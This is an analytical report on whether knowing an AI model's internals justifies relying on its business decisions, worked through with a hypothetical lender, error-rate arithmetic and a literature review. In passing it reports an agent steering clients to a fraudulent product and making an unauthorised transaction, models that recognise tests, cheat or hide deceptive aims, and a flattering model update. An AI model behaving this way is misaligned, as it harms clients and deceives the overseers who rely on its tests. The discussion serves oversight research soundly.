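# Whether understanding how an AI model works internally justifies relying on its business decisions

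## What it means to have good reason to rely on an automated decision

Companies use artificial intelligence (AI) models to approve loans, sort insurance claims, set prices and answer customers. Most of these models follow rules that a computer fitted to past data, rather than rules that a programmer wrote. A fitted rule may consist of a few dozen numbers or many billions. So a bank can use a model every day even if nobody on its staff can explain how the model turns an applicant's details into a decision.

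A firm deciding whether to rely on a model can use behavioural testing, which means feeding the model chosen inputs and judging the outputs. It can also look for internal evidence by studying the model's structure, its weights (the numbers fitted during training) and its activations (the numbers a neural network computes while processing an input). People disagree about whether internal evidence gives a firm better grounds for relying on a model than testing alone. The dispute is hard to follow without some definitions, because people use both "trust" and "transparency" to mean several different things.

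### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

In *Trust in automation*, a review of research on how people work with automated machinery, Lee and See (2004) distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is an act. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Someone can trust a system without relying on it, as when an operator trusts a controller but has no time to switch it on. People may also have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments on AI advice. For example, a loan officer whose employer requires her to use a scoring model relies on it whether or not she trusts it.

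Trustworthiness is a system's actual ability to do what someone trusts it to do. Trusting a system that lacks this ability is dangerous. Lee and See recall the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its crew left the steering to a faulty navigation system. The opposite mistake costs money less visibly, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), from the British government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, calls these two errors misplaced trust and unjustified mistrust.

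"Trust" in an automated decision can mean willingness to rely on it. Many philosophers would object to this use of the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* explains that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance, such as relying on an alarm clock, can only be disappointed. On that view, a lender relies on its scoring model but does not trust it. The distinction is fair, but it matters little for a business decision, because the question of when the willingness to rely is justified stays the same.

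A more important observation in the same entry is that trust usually has three parts: A trusts B to do X. Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, apply this to AI. They argue that all trust in AI is trust that the model will keep to some "contract" within some context, and that nobody can discuss it usefully until the contract is explicit. Shen (2022), in *Trust in AI*, defines the contract formally as stated tasks on a stated range of data, with a rule for what counts as success. The question "Can we trust the model?" therefore can't be answered without specifying what the model is trusted to do, and in what context. A lender may have excellent grounds for trusting a model to rank salaried applicants by their risk of default but none for trusting it with the self-employed. Even a model that ranks everyone accurately may discriminate by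 race, and an accuracy test is the wrong way to check for that.

The encyclopedia distinguishes trust that is rational on the evidence from trust in someone who really is trustworthy. The distinction matters because a firm can sometimes have good evidence for trusting a bad model. CDEI uses "justified trust" only for cases where the system deserves it. That definition does not help a firm that is still deciding, because the firm does not yet know whether the system deserves trust.

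Jacovi and colleagues offer a more usable condition, which is that trust is warranted if changing the model's trustworthiness would change the trust. Suppose users trust a model because its interface looks polished. They would go on trusting it if someone ruined its predictions, so their trust is unwarranted even if the model is superb. Researchers can test for this by measuring people's trust, making the model worse, and measuring trust again. Applying the condition to a firm's evidence, this report defines justified trust as willingness to rely on a system based on evidence that would look different if the system were unreliable.

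Researchers who run experiments with people mostly measure appropriate reliance, a narrower concept that means accepting a system's output when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Raees and Papangelis point out that a user who accepts everything from a highly accurate system will do well on average but still not rely on it appropriately, because she would have accepted the errors too. The measure also doesn't capture people's reasons. Karnatak, Van Kleek and Shadbolt (2026) observe in *Epistemic Trustworthiness in Generative AI* that one user may accept a correct answer after checking the evidence and another because the interface encouraged deference.

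Appropriate reliance presupposes somebody who looks at each output. Where a lender automates its decisions entirely, nobody does, and the lender in effect decides once, for the model as a whole. It could still use case-by-case knowledge to choose which applications to hand to a human. Jacovi and colleagues imagine a model that is right only half the time, no better than a coin, until an explanation of its behaviour reveals that it does much better on certain kinds of case. Its accuracy has not moved, yet its user now knows when to believe it. (Test results broken down by group could reveal the same pattern, so the example is an argument for knowing where a model fails. It is not yet an argument for looking inside.)

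### The systems, and how much of them a firm can see

The scorecard is the oldest kind of system considered here. It assigns points for income, existing debts and payment history, adds them up and compares the total with a cut-off, all of which a clerk could do on paper.

A machine-learned scoring model takes much the same inputs and also returns a score, but it uses a far more complicated rule fitted by a computer, such as a neural network. In a simple linear model, the mathematics shows how each input changes the output. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Bank for International Settlements, contrasts this with deep neural networks, where thousands of parameters interact non-linearly and nobody can conclusively attribute the output to particular combinations of inputs.

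Large language models have billions of parameters. They produce text by repeatedly estimating which words or word fragments are likely to come next and picking one of the likely candidates at random, so the same question can get different answers. They are also general-purpose, which makes them harder to test. A lender can check a scoring model's predictions against which borrowers later defaulted, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues note that for many uses of a language model, it is hard to find agreed right answers to test against.

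An agent is a language model connected to tools, so its output can trigger actions. Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access*, imagine a financial advisory firm that deploys a third-party agent able to search a document store and execute transactions. Over several weeks the agent starts steering clients toward a fraudulent product, and it eventually triggers a transaction nobody authorised. The cause might be poisoned training data, a corrupted document in the store, or weak checks on the transaction tool. Even perfect knowledge of the model's weights would not reveal a corrupted document.

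How much evidence a firm can gather depends on its access to the model. With the least access, it has only the developer's published scores on test cases the developer chose. With black-box access, it can freely query the model on its own cases, such as last year's applicants. With white-box access, meaning full access to the internals, it can also read the weights and activations and retrain the model to see what changes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) adds a category that can accompany any of these levels, "outside-the-box" access to such things as training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Because white-box access normally includes the ability to query, internal evidence in practice supplements behavioural testing and seldom replaces it, so its value to a firm depends on what it adds to that testing.

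The label in between, "grey-box", has more than one meaning. Casper and colleagues use it for a limited view of the internals, such as the probabilities a language model assigns to its next word. Dehghantanha and Homayoun use it for a firm that holds a system's logs, prompts and document store but not the weights, which they consider the most common position in practice. A vendor who advertises a grey-box audit may therefore mean that the auditors saw a little of the model's internals or none of them.

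*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that even professional evaluators can often only query the most advanced models, and only at the developer's discretion, though government institutes in the United States and Britain have had deeper access. An ordinary company that rents such a model is unlikely to get more access. It could run a model with published weights instead, but then it needs people who can interpret them. Otherwise it depends on an expert's report of the internal evidence, so it has no better reason to trust the model than it has to trust the expert.

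### Four things called transparency

An interpretable model is one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output, such as a small decision tree. An after-the-fact explanation is an account of an output that a separate method produces once the model has decided. An example is that the bank would have made the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000 instead of £30,000. A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that a language model writes before its answer. Studying the internals means examining the weights and activations of a model too complex to follow directly, to work out what it computes.

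The official terms do not match these exactly. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues use "explainability" for why a model produced an output and "interpretability" for how its inner workings produced it, and they acknowledge that the US standards institute NIST uses the two words the other way round. Both words therefore need to be defined whenever they are used.

Worse, two of the four may involve no internal evidence. Many after-the-fact methods only query the model with slightly altered inputs and summarise how the outputs change, and a reasoning trace is itself an output. Either might still be a good guide to what happens inside the model, but somebody has to show that it is faithful, meaning that it describes what produced the decision.

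An accurate view of a model's workings is also not enough to justify relying on it. According to Jacovi and colleagues, a user can gain trust this way only if she understands the model's true reasoning and it matches what she already has grounds to regard as good reasoning. A layman can read a small decision tree for a specialist's problem and still be unable to judge whether to believe it. A loan officer who sees that a tree splits on postcode learns something important only if she knows that postcode can stand in for race. Testing justifies reliance only if the test cases resemble the cases the model will be used on. This condition fails under distribution shift, when the two sets of cases differ.

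Fairness is also a reason to want explanations, separate from reliability. Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine quoted in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021), thinks careful testing should be enough for many medical models, as it is for drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands. But he wants the law to require a causal explanation when a model automatically denies someone a loan, to ensure that the denial is fair. A lender might owe refused applicants that explanation even if it gave the lender no better reason to rely on the model.

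### A lender with 100,000 decisions a year

A hypothetical lender automates 100,000 loan decisions a year and is considering a new scoring model. The lender worries that the model might have a hidden fault that treats a class of applicants wrongly but doesn't show up in the model's overall accuracy. The figures in this example are invented.

Before seeing any evidence, the lender puts the chance of such a fault at 10%. It then runs a set of tests that 95% of sound models and 40% of faulty models pass. The model passes. Inspectors then examine its internals and either clear it or hold it back. Either of two teams could do this inspection. Team A clears 90% of sound models and 30% of faulty models that passed the tests. Team B clears 90% of both.

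It is easiest to picture 10,000 candidate models and count the survivors.

| Stage | Sound models left | Faulty models left | Chance that a surviving model is faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10% |
| Passed the tests | 8,550 | 400 | 4.5% |
| Passed, then cleared by team A | 7,695 | 120 | 1.5% |
| Passed, then cleared by team B | 7,695 | 360 | 4.5% |

The same sum in odds, for team A, is

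$$\frac{1}{9} \times \frac{0.40}{0.95} \times \frac{0.30}{0.90} \approx 0.016,$$

or a probability of about 1.5%. The last fraction is the whole contribution of the inspection. For team B it is 0.90/0.90, which is 1, and multiplying by 1 changes nothing. Team B may have worked for months and written a detailed and entirely accurate report on how the model functions. Its verdict would have been just as likely had the model been faulty, so it gives the lender no further reason to rely on the model.

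Suppose a fault spoils one decision in fifty, or 2,000 a year. Averaged over many lenders in this position, the tests alone leave about 89 spoiled decisions a year per lender. Team A's inspection reduces that to about 31, but it also holds back 855 of the 8,550 sound models. A model that team A refuses to clear has roughly a one in four chance of being faulty, while one that team B refuses to clear has the same 4.5% chance as before.

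A lender could not easily tell the teams apart by their approval rates, because team A approves 87% of the models it reviews and team B approves 90%. The teams differ in how they treat faulty models, and finding that out requires models with known faults.

The 30% also refers only to faulty models *that have already passed the tests*, which is easy to overlook. Suppose inspectors spotted every fault that the tests would have caught anyway, and otherwise flagged one model in ten at random. Working alone, they would look impressive. They would clear only 36% of faulty models against 90% of sound ones, and their approval would cut the chance of a fault from 10% to about 4.3%, slightly better than the tests manage. But after the tests they would be no more useful than team B, because they would flag one in ten of the remaining models whether or not it was faulty. Engineers who argue for the safety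 of critical software have long combined different lines of evidence in the hope of more confidence than any one gives alone, and *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* examines this idea. In the lender's case, inspection adds confidence only to the extent that the inspectors catch faults that the tests miss.

The arithmetic cannot say whether real inspections resemble team A's or team B's. That is the question to put to the evidence.

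## Arguments over whether understanding is needed

An inspection like team A's costs money and rejects some sound models, so a lender could reasonably ask whether it needs one. Some philosophers and computer scientists think a good record is enough to justify relying on a model. Others think nobody should rely on a model in a serious matter without understanding it. Still others think both sides neglect the institutions around the model, or how a system responds when people question it.

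### Reliability without understanding

Shen starts from the contract described earlier. If B is everything the lender knows about how a model behaves, the model's trustworthiness on the contract is a probability:

$$P(\text{the model succeeds on the contract} \mid B)$$

How the lender arrives at this probability depends on its data. If it has many cases with known outcomes from the population it will lend to, it can measure the model's success directly and put error bars on the result, which Shen calls estimation. If those cases do not exist yet, or nobody has precisely defined the task, the lender has to reason from other cases to the ones it cares about, which is inference. Shen advises using estimation wherever possible.

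The argument that understanding is unnecessary then runs as follows.

1. To trust a model is to expect it to succeed on a contract.
2. Whether it succeeds depends only on its outputs.
3. Anyone who can run the model at will can find out its outputs on any data.
4. So the ability to run the model is sufficient for judging whether to trust it.

Shen also argues that on many real problems nobody can judge a model without running it. Programmers may trust a short program after reading it, but they test long ones. The computer scientist Donald Knuth once warned readers about bugs in some code because he had only proved it correct, not tried it. Shen therefore calls free querying both necessary and sufficient, but concedes that knowing the internals can be enough for a simple model with a simple contract. A scorecard is such a case, though anyone who can read one can also run it on paper.

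The weak point is the step from seeing outputs to judging success. A lender that runs a scoring model on an application gets a score, but it learns whether the applicant will repay only much later, and only if it makes the loan. The lender also cannot yet run the model on next year's applicants, so it always relies partly on what Shen calls inference.

"Any data" can also mean a great deal of data. A scorecard with ten fields and five bands in each has about 9.8 million possible inputs, all of which a computer could test. A 20-word prompt from a vocabulary of 50,000 words has about 10<sup>94</sup> possibilities. Shen's conclusion holds for a tester who has unlimited time and knows the right answers, and Shen grants that real testing can take enormous effort.

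Shen finds uses for looking inside a model under these conditions. Someone who sees how a model works can think up cases likely to break it, even without data on them. She may also recognise that the model is unfair before anyone has settled which definition of fairness to put in the contract. Shen thinks internal evidence is especially good for exposing faults. One image classifier recognised chocolate sauce partly by the presence of a spoon, and anyone who knew this could predict that it would fail on sauce without a spoon. Evidence that a model reasons properly is much less conclusive, and Shen would still want tests after dozens of such findings.

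The spoon finding counts as part of B, so Shen's formula allows internal evidence if it changes someone's prediction of what the model will do. Team B's reports did not meet that condition. Relying on an explanation also has a drawback, because the lender must then ask whether it can trust the explanation as well as the model.

Medicine is the usual precedent for relying on things nobody understands. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and psychiatrists are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Doctors have also harmed patients by relying on mistaken theories. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue made breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed they were wrong.

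A plausible account of why something should work is no substitute for checking that it does. But the precedent proves less than it seems to. The surgeons had a mistaken theory of the body, and they could not take a body apart and run it again. Engineers with white-box access can inspect and change any number in a model and see what happens, so they can test their explanations in ways the surgeons could not.

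The general philosophical theory behind the appeal to good results is process reliabilism, which Alvin Goldman developed. It holds that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Someone with a reliable espresso machine can expect the next cup to be good without knowing how the machine works. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, apply this theory to computer simulations, which often take more steps than any person could check. Their version, computational reliabilism, holds that belief in a simulation's result is justified if the simulation is reliable, even if nobody can follow its steps.

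On its own, the rule has the same drawback as CDEI's definition of justified trust, since it does not help someone who has yet to find out whether the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek therefore add a demand that standard reliabilism rejects, which is that researchers must also be able to defend their reasons for thinking the process reliable. Those reasons can come from four sources:

- checks that the program carries out its mathematics correctly and that its results match the world
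- agreement between models built in different ways
- the track record of similar methods
- expert knowledge, which they consider weak by itself

They admit that they cannot say where this chain of justification ends.

These sources depend more on looking inside the program than the theory suggests. To check that a program carries out its mathematics correctly, someone has to examine the program. Nobody can check a fitted credit model's rule this way, because nobody wrote down what the rule was supposed to be. The lender would therefore lose part of what Durán and Formanek regard as the strongest support for relying on the model.

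*Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025) extends the theory to machine learning and argues that accuracy is not enough. Durán's main example is a neural network that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained in 2016 on about 1,850 identity photographs to distinguish convicted or wanted criminals from other people. It scored 0.954 on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect separation. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with random labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found a real pattern in the photographs. Durán argues that this still does not justify believing that a person is a criminal, because criminality depends on laws and social conditions that the network did not account for. He holds that a reliable algorithm must also draw on the relevant science and survive debate and replication.

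Durán thinks transparency would not have helped, since a list of the functions that produced an output does not justify believing it. But he allows in a footnote that someone might discover which features of the photographs the network used and object that those features have no scientific bearing on crime. That seems right, so the example supports examining how the network works about as well as it supports reliabilism. It is mainly evidence against relying on the accuracy score alone.

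Durán adds that an algorithm may be reliable in only one setting. He says that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but that in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched local doctors' judgment. A lender faces the same risk when it buys a model with a good record elsewhere.

### The case for understanding

The opposite view is common in official documents. Shen quotes NIST as saying that explainability is needed to determine whether an AI system is trustworthy. Arguments for this view are harder to find, but Rudin (2018) makes one in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*.

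Rudin argues that an after-the-fact explanation cannot be perfectly faithful to a black box, because if it were, it could replace the black box. Some explanations must therefore be wrong, and a user who cannot tell which ones has no reason to trust either the explanations or the model. Because an interpretable model needs no separate explanation and usually predicts just as well, Rudin concludes that people should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions.

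Evidence supports the claim about accuracy, at least for data with meaningful fields, such as a credit file. Rudin helped to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid. The algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and the team gained much more by interpreting the results, which exposed problems in the data. She also discusses COMPAS, a proprietary model that American courts use to predict reoffending. It is about as accurate as a three-rule model that uses only age and the number of past crimes. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if people mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain an error.

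Rudin, whose experience included financial risk, had not yet encountered a high-stakes application that needed a black box. For a lender choosing a scoring model, this is a strong argument for one that people can read. It holds even if understanding isn't necessary for trust, because the lender loses nothing by choosing a readable model that predicts as well as a black box. But the argument does not extend to a language model that answers customers' letters, since no small decision tree could do that job.

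Her claim about explanations is less convincing. She argues that if an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, nobody can trust the explanation, "and thus one cannot trust the original black box." But a poor explanation isn't evidence that the model is poor, and it doesn't change any good test results the lender already had.

An explanation of one decision can be exactly true without reproducing the rest of the model, so the claim that explanations must be wrong is too strong. For example, anyone who can query a bank's model can check whether the bank would have made the loan if the applicant had earned £45,000.

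Rudin is more persuasive about people who have to combine a model's output with their own knowledge. COMPAS takes no account of how serious the current offence is, so judges have to allow for that themselves, and Rudin suspects that many do not know it. A judge who assumes that the score includes the offence will give it too little weight. A loan officer who hears that an applicant has just lost his job faces a similar problem. (In both cases, a list of the model's inputs might be all that is needed.)

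Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, discusses large language models in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). He writes that firms keep AI out of many high-stakes financial settings because they cannot fully limit its behaviour and a few mistakes could be very harmful. He thinks that understanding a model's internals could help to set bounds on its possible errors. He adds that the law can block the use of an opaque model in mortgage lending, because lenders must be able to explain their decisions.

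This is different from a complaint about average accuracy. A model that errs once in 10,000 cases may be excellent for most jobs but unusable for one where a single error costs £50 million. A firm can limit the damage by capping the payments a model may approve, or by requiring a human signature above some amount, and these limits hold whatever happens inside the model. But they would not catch a long run of small errors, such as refusing loans to people who should have had them, so Amodei's argument still applies to those.

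Amodei also argues that outward behaviour is unreliable evidence when a model is suspected of deceit. He compares questioning a model about its honesty to asking someone whether he is a terrorist. He hopes for the equivalent of a medical scan that would reveal most kinds of fault, which developers would use alongside other methods. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. When he wrote, Anthropic had found about 30 million features (patterns of activation that correspond to recognisable concepts) in a mid-sized model. He thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts, so researchers had found perhaps 3% at best. Amodei has a commercial interest in the argument, because Anthropic planned to use interpretability to win business in industries that value explanations.

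*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the workings of neural networks, makes the argument more generally. Two models can give the same answers on a test, and so get the same score, even if one uses a sound method and the other uses a shortcut that happens to work on the test cases. The survey mentions other weaknesses of behavioural testing, including test questions that leak into training data, models that recognise a test, and models that change after their evaluation. It concludes that people need internal analysis to find aims that a model's outputs conceal, to give guarantees about unfamiliar inputs, and to verify that a model lacks some capability, since a behavioural test can show only that a capability is present.

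The difference between the two models matters only if they would disagree on some case the lender will meet. The argument therefore depends on how much real cases differ from test cases, which varies widely between uses.

Barez and colleagues also report that internal explanations are often incomplete, because an analyst may find one route by which a model produces a behaviour without finding the others. An analyst who cannot exclude other routes cannot verify that a capability is absent. The argument by Barez and colleagues therefore shows why complete internal analysis would be valuable for this purpose, but the analysis is not yet complete. They add that many researchers assume that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

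Evidence about a model's internals can itself depend on the model's behaviour. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, point out that researchers often work out what a component does by altering it and watching how the model's outputs change. If a lender's inspectors study its model only on inputs that the testers have already tried, they may miss the same faults, and then their approval adds very little.

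### What permission to use a model should depend on

In *The Open-Box Fallacy*, Konrad, Adam and colleagues (2026) separate how a model works from whether someone should be allowed to use it for a given purpose. They agree that internal evidence is relevant to that decision, but consider it a fallacy to treat such evidence as decisive.

Some argue that permission to use a model should cover a specific task rather than the model in general, because a model can do one task well and a similar one badly. They add that societies already authorise experts whose thinking nobody can inspect, relying on exams, supervision, liability, appeals and the power to withdraw a licence. They infer that understanding how a model works is unnecessary where someone can check its outputs independently, and not enough where nobody monitors the system or is accountable for it.

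Their alternative is a standard called Verification Coverage, which has six components. Suppose the hypothetical lender will use its new model only for salaried applicants and has checked it against past loans. The head of credit is accountable for the model, and refused applicants receive reasons and can appeal. But the lender has no plan to monitor the model after launch and has not decided what would lead it to stop using the model.

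| Component | Question | US credit regime | The lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain coverage | How much of the real use falls within the approved purpose? | High | 1 |
| Verifier strength | Can someone check the outputs, and how well? | Medium | 1 |
| Monitoring maturity | Would anyone detect failures after launch? | Low | 0 |
| Accountability clarity | Does a named party answer for the system? | High | 1 |
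| Contestability | Can affected people get reasons and appeal? | High | 1 |
| Revocation readiness | Has the firm decided what would trigger withdrawal? | Medium | 0 |

Konrad and colleagues supply the ratings of the American credit regime. The last column applies their scoring method to the invented lender, with 1 for a component that is present and well documented and 0 for one that is not. The overall result is the lowest score:

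$$\min(1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0) = 0$$

A zero on any required component means no permission. The lender's average of 0.67 would look respectable and hide both gaps. Paying for team A's inspection might improve the lender's ability to check the model, but the result would still be zero because both gaps would remain. Weak monitoring also occurs outside credit. Konrad and colleagues cite a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States, which found that the documents for only 62 included a prospective study of performance after launch.

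A lender could satisfy all six requirements and still have a faulty model. Having the procedures in place gives the lender no reason to think the model is sound, because they would look the same either way. They are useful because they can limit how long a fault lasts, which may be more valuable than an inspection.

On the earlier figures, the tests alone leave an average of 89 spoiled decisions a year, and team A's inspection reduces that to 31. If the lender skips the inspection but uses monitoring to find and withdraw a faulty model after three months, the average for the first year falls to about 22, and the lender turns away no sound models. Inspection and monitoring together reduce it to about 8.

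Three months is optimistic, because many borrowers take longer than that to default. Worse, an applicant whom the model wrongly refuses never gets a chance to repay, so monitoring repayments will not reveal the mistake, though an appeal might. This supports Konrad and colleagues, who refuse to let one strong component make up for a weak one. It is also a reason to find such faults before launch.

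Konrad and colleagues concede that inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect a deceptive aim, but argue that detection does not provide control. They cite a clinical study in which a model's activations contained information about hazards that was often missing from its answers. But a lender that finds a fault it cannot fix can still benefit by declining to use the model.

### Coherent answers and the comparison with human experts

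The argument from licensing compares AI systems with people. A surgeon needs qualifications and a record of good work before she may operate, but nobody needs a theory of how her mind works. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a professor of mathematical genomics, take the comparison further in an article for Warwick Business School. People cannot inspect one another's brains, so they ask for reasons, change an assumption to see whether the answer changes, and point out contradictions with earlier statements. Chater and Myers propose treating AI systems the same way throughout their use. They think practical trust may depend most on whether a system behaves coherently, responds to challenges and corrects itself.

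One objection is that people share a cognitive architecture, so one person can assume that another's stated reasons are related to her real ones. This assumption is much less safe for a language model. One reply is that people's stated reasons are unreliable too. Psychologists have found that people often confabulate, sincerely giving plausible but invented accounts of their own choices. Conversation works anyway because people test these accounts.

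The reply makes people look more like models, but it does not show that cross-examination works on models. It would work only if faulty models answered less coherently than sound ones. If a model contradicts itself, at least one of its answers is wrong. Coherence is weaker evidence, because a language model can learn to be convincing without being correct. Konrad and colleagues cite research in which training on human feedback made some models' wrong answers more persuasive to human judges. Chater and Myers themselves warn that a coherent system may still be deceiving its users. A credit-scoring model cannot hold a conversation, so the lender can only change an input and run it again, which is ordinary behavioural testing.

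Some philosophers think that comparing AI with people exposes a double standard. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, worry that critics hold automated decisions to an unrealistic standard because they overestimate how transparent people are. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, rejects the argument that the concern that AI should be more transparent is mistaken because opaque AI is at least as transparent as human decision-makers. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also defend a higher standard for algorithms in some situations.

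The conclusion does not follow from equal opacity alone. Even if a model and a loan officer were equally opaque today, the model might be much easier to make less opaque. A bank with white-box access can copy a model, change one number in it and run it again overnight, but it can't do anything like that with a loan officer. People may accept opaque experts only because they have no alternative.

Critics of the comparison with human employees can also argue that people fail in familiar ways. Employers know that tired staff make slips and that junior staff miss unusual cases, so they can arrange supervision accordingly. One reply is that employers learned this from experience, and firms can likewise learn how a model fails by recording its errors. This reply is reasonable for a model that stays the same and does one job.

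Exams are a harder case, because they rely on human abilities occurring together in predictable ways. An examiner who has tested an accountant on consolidated accounts does not need to check that she can count. The examiner would need to check this with a language model, since models have been able to recognise letters yet failed to count them. Success on one task is therefore weaker evidence about a model than about a person, so the lender needs more tests. This does not show that someone must look inside the model.

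The more serious difference is that one model repeats the same error in every decision. The lender could instead employ 50 loan officers, who decide 2,000 cases each. If each officer independently had the same 4.5% chance of a fault that the model still had after its tests, the average number of spoiled decisions would be 89 a year either way. Typically, about two officers would be faulty, and each would spoil 40 decisions. The model would most likely spoil none, but it would have a 4.5% chance of spoiling 2,000, all in the same class of applicants. If other lenders buy the same model, those applicants cannot escape the fault by going elsewhere.

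The reply is that repetition also makes an error easier to correct. Shen notes that a model always gives the same output for the same input, provided that the random settings are the same too. Once somebody notices a fault, the lender can reproduce it, fix it for all future applicants and rerun old applications to find the people it wrongly refused. It could not do this with the half-remembered judgments of 50 officers. (Officers who trained together may also share a prejudice, so their errors are less independent than the example assumes.)

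This reply works only if somebody notices the fault. If wrongly refused applicants never appeal, the lender's repayment records will not show the mistake. With faults of this kind, thousands of decisions depend on a single judgment the lender makes before launch, so it has more reason to pay for any evidence that its tests cannot provide.

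## How much a record of tests can establish

In the lender's example, 40% of faulty models passed the tests, which is a poor result for a fault that spoils one decision in fifty. If the lender picked test cases at random from its real applicants and knew the right decision for each, 45 cases would catch the fault about as often, and 150 would catch it 95% of the time. Any lender has more past applications than that. A fault this common therefore goes undetected mainly because the test cases differ from the real ones or because nobody knows the right answers, and more tests of the same kind would fix neither problem.

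### What a run without errors proves

Suppose a model makes errors at an unknown rate *p*. The chance that it gets *n* independent cases right in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The larger *p* is, the more surprising a clean run becomes, and statisticians conventionally draw the line where a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. The highest error rate still compatible with the tests then solves

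$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n\ln(1-p) = \ln 0.05 \approx -3.$$

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 tests without an error, a firm can put the error rate below 1%. To put it below 1 in 10,000, the firm needs about 30,000 error-free tests.

To use the rule, the lender has to define an error. It could count any decision that its senior underwriters would reverse after reading the whole file. A default does not show that the decision was wrong, because a lender that accepts a 5% risk expects one such loan in twenty to fail. At 15 minutes a file, the underwriters would need 7,500 hours to review 30,000 tests. If they found no errors, the lender could put the error rate below 1 in 10,000, which still allows up to ten wrong decisions a year if it makes 100,000. Reducing that limit to one a year would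 take 300,000 tests without an error, or three years' worth of applications.

Good models will often fail such a test. A model that errs once in 30,000 cases has a third of the error rate the lender allows, yet it has a 63% chance of making at least one error in 30,000 tests. A single error raises the limit from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, so the lender needs about 47,000 tests to support the same claim.

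The probability that the model's error rate is below the limit depends on both the test record and how common bad models were to begin with, as in the earlier count of 10,000 candidates, so it may not be 95%. The limit applies to the average error rate across all applicants, and the rate for a particular group could be higher. If only 300 of the 30,000 test cases involve people who recently became self-employed, the clean record supports only a limit of 1% for that group. If 1,000 such people apply each year, all ten of the permitted errors could affect them.

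### Where the assumptions fail

The rule of three assumes that the test cases are independent and come from the population the model will serve. It also assumes that the lender knows the right answers and will keep using the model it tested. Each of these assumptions often fails in business.

Independence fails when test cases resemble one another. A lender short of real files might write 300 template applications and produce 100 versions of each by changing names and amounts. If the model handles every version of a template alike, the lender has run 300 tests, whatever its spreadsheet shows. Survey statisticians allow for this with an effective sample size,

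$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho},$$

where *m* is the number of versions of each template and *ρ* measures how far their results agree, from 0 to 1. With full agreement, 30,000 tests shrink to 300, and the limit rises to 1%, or 1,000 wrong decisions a year. Even when *ρ* is only 0.1, they shrink to about 2,750, which allows roughly 109.

The population changes whenever interest rates rise, a large employer closes or the lender starts taking applications through brokers. This distribution shift turns what Shen calls estimation back into inference. A model can even cause the shift. Shen describes how a model with good average accuracy may serve a minority badly, so that its members stop using the service and disappear from later data. The next tests then contain even fewer of the cases the model gets wrong.

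A model's good record on some tasks may not carry over to others, even when the customers stay the same. In a 2023 field experiment, Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants access to GPT-4. Konrad and colleagues report that the AI improved productivity and quality on many consulting tasks. But on one complex managerial task beyond its ability, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach a correct solution than those who worked without it. GPT-4 is long out of date, so the figure is no guide to a current product, but the experiment is still useful because the good and bad results came from the same line of work. A lender that has tested a language model on summarising loan applications has learned little about whether it can spot a forged payslip.

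It is particularly hard to check a lending model's refusals, because refused applicants never get the chance to repay. A lender can find out how some of them would have done by lending to a random sample. Suppose the model refuses 30,000 people, 2,000 of them wrongly, and the lender accepts 300 of the 30,000. Refused applicants normally default 30% of the time, but the wrongly refused group would default only 5% of the time. The sample will contain about 20 people from that group. If the lender examines them separately, it will see perhaps one default instead of the expected six, which is good evidence of a fault. If it looks only at the total, it will see about 85 defaults instead of 90, a difference too small to notice. At a loss of £5,000 each, those 85 defaults cost about £425,000, less whatever interest the other borrowers pay.

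Tests of language models are often hard to mark. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used another language model to find cheating in long records of AI agents' actions. It checked this marker against examples that people had identified, but warns that the marker may still miss cases, so the measured rates are lower bounds. A model can also get the right answer in a way it couldn't at work. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases where an agent solves a test task with information it would not have in the setting the test imitates. The agent's score then partly measures how well it finds leaked answers.

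The supplier of a rented model may change it after the lender has tested it. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a public update to GPT-4o that had made the model flatter its users, a case that Konrad and colleagues mention. Customers who had tested the earlier version had no test results for the new one. A lender can sometimes insist on a fixed version, but its own staff may then rewrite the instructions or add documents for the model to consult, so the old tests no longer cover the system in use.

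### Two models with the same score

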